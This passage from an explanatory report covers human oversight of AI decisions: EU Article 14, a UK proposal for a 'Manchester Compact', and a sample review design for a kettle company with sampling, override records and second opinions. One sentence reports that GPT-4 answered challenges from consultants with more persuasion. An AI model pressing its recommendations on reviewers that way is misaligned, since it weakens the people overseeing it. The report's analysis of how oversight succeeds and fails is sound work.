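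| Understand the system's abilities and limits | Warnings about weak spots helped people identify difficult birds but not fake hotel reviews |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Specialists usually chose their AI agent's option, but few mentioned the agent when explaining why |
| Disregard or reverse its output | At MIT Solve, screeners reversed fewer wrong recommendations when they saw written reasons |

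Article 14 also requires a way to interrupt the system, which helps only if somebody notices a problem in time. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or a maximum share of correct answers that they may wrongly overrule. A company could therefore meet all the design requirements and still end up with less accurate decisions. Because oversight must be "effective", regulators could ask for test results, and a company that already measures its overrides would have some.

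The United Kingdom is seeking an international agreement on a broader principle. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham is mainly concerned with AI that could soon improve itself without human direction. He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

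- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors

This is a political call, not a law, and it doesn't specify who must approve what. People can keep control in this sense while letting an AI make thousands of decisions within limits they set. Requiring a person to approve each decision would be much harder to defend, because someone reviewing a very accurate AI can easily add more errors than they remove.

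A person with the right to step in still has to tell when the AI is going wrong, which is the difficult part. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. The guardrail on independent checks may do more for control than the one on stepping in, because outside experts can test a system before anyone depends on a reviewer to notice its faults.

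### A design for the kettle company

The company can start by matching each kind of decision to a form of oversight.

| Decision | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Wording of adverts | AI decides within a list of permitted claims, and a person reads 20 a week at random |
| Online prices | AI decides within a price range, and an alert goes to a manager who can stop it |
| Safety assessments | An engineer reviews every uncertain or unusual case, and a random sample of the rest |
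| Order for a mould | An engineer and a finance manager both approve |
| Which customers to serve | People decide after the AI has set out the options |

**Which cases to review.** Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that Alex Moehring, one of the researchers who studied radiologists, suggests automating decisions in which the AI is highly confident and giving people the harder ones. In the earlier example, the AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions. If 8 of those errors fall among 100 cases it marks as uncertain, a reviewer who reads only those 100, and still catches 50% of errors and wrongly reverses 3% of right answers, would fix four errors and introduce about three. The results would improve slightly for a tenth of the work, whereas reviewing all 1,000 decisions made them much worse.

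This depends on the AI being uncertain about the cases it is likely to get wrong, so people also need to check a random sample of the cases that would otherwise go unreviewed. If they check 300 of these carefully and find no errors, the error rate among the unreviewed cases is probably below 1%. That may still be too high for severe faults, in which case the company should check more cases or use a separate safety test.

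The reviewer should see the original evidence and record a view before seeing the AI's recommendation. The AI's past error rate on similar cases is then more useful than its arguments, especially since GPT-4 responded with more persuasion when consultants challenged it. For an exploratory decision, the reviewer also needs the written goal and the best option that the team rejected.

The company should time a few careful reviews to estimate how many safety assessments the engineer can handle. If more arrive, it can add an engineer, slow the AI down or decide openly which cases will go without review. Software can also speed up checking, for example by opening the test result behind each claim.

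**What the reviewer may do.** A reviewer should be able to pause a decision at once without asking anyone, because a pause is usually easy to undo. Replacing the AI's answer is riskier, and a second opinion can prevent many harmful overrides. In the earlier example of full review, the reviewer made 5 helpful overrides and 30 harmful ones. If a second person read only those 35 cases and confirmed 90% of the helpful overrides and 10% of the harmful ones, the remaining overrides would fix four or five errors and spoil three right answers. No one should penalize a reviewer for an honest override that turns out badly, because reviewers would then learn to agree with the AI.

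For each override, the company should record the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's first view, the final decision, the reason for it and, later, the outcome. If 27 of 40 overrides turn out to have helped, the reviewers are very probably improving the results, but 22 of 40 could easily be luck. Where outcomes take years, a panel can judge between the AI's recommendation and the final decision without being told which is which.

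Even good records may not show whether the person or the AI was right, because the company usually sees only the result of the option it chose. Qi and Wang cite an analysis by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. For cheap, reversible decisions such as adverts, the company can toss a coin to settle some disagreements and then compare the results, but it shouldn't do this with safety assessments.

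Never overruling the AI is a warning sign. If the random sample suggests that the AI is wrong on 2% of cases, and a reviewer has approved 500 in a row, about ten errors have probably got through. Missing planted errors and only ever changing the wording are signs of the same problem. If harmful overrides still outnumber helpful ones after the company has reduced the workload and tried a second opinion, it should stop reviewing that kind of case one by one. The reviewers should instead set the AI's limits and investigate its failures.
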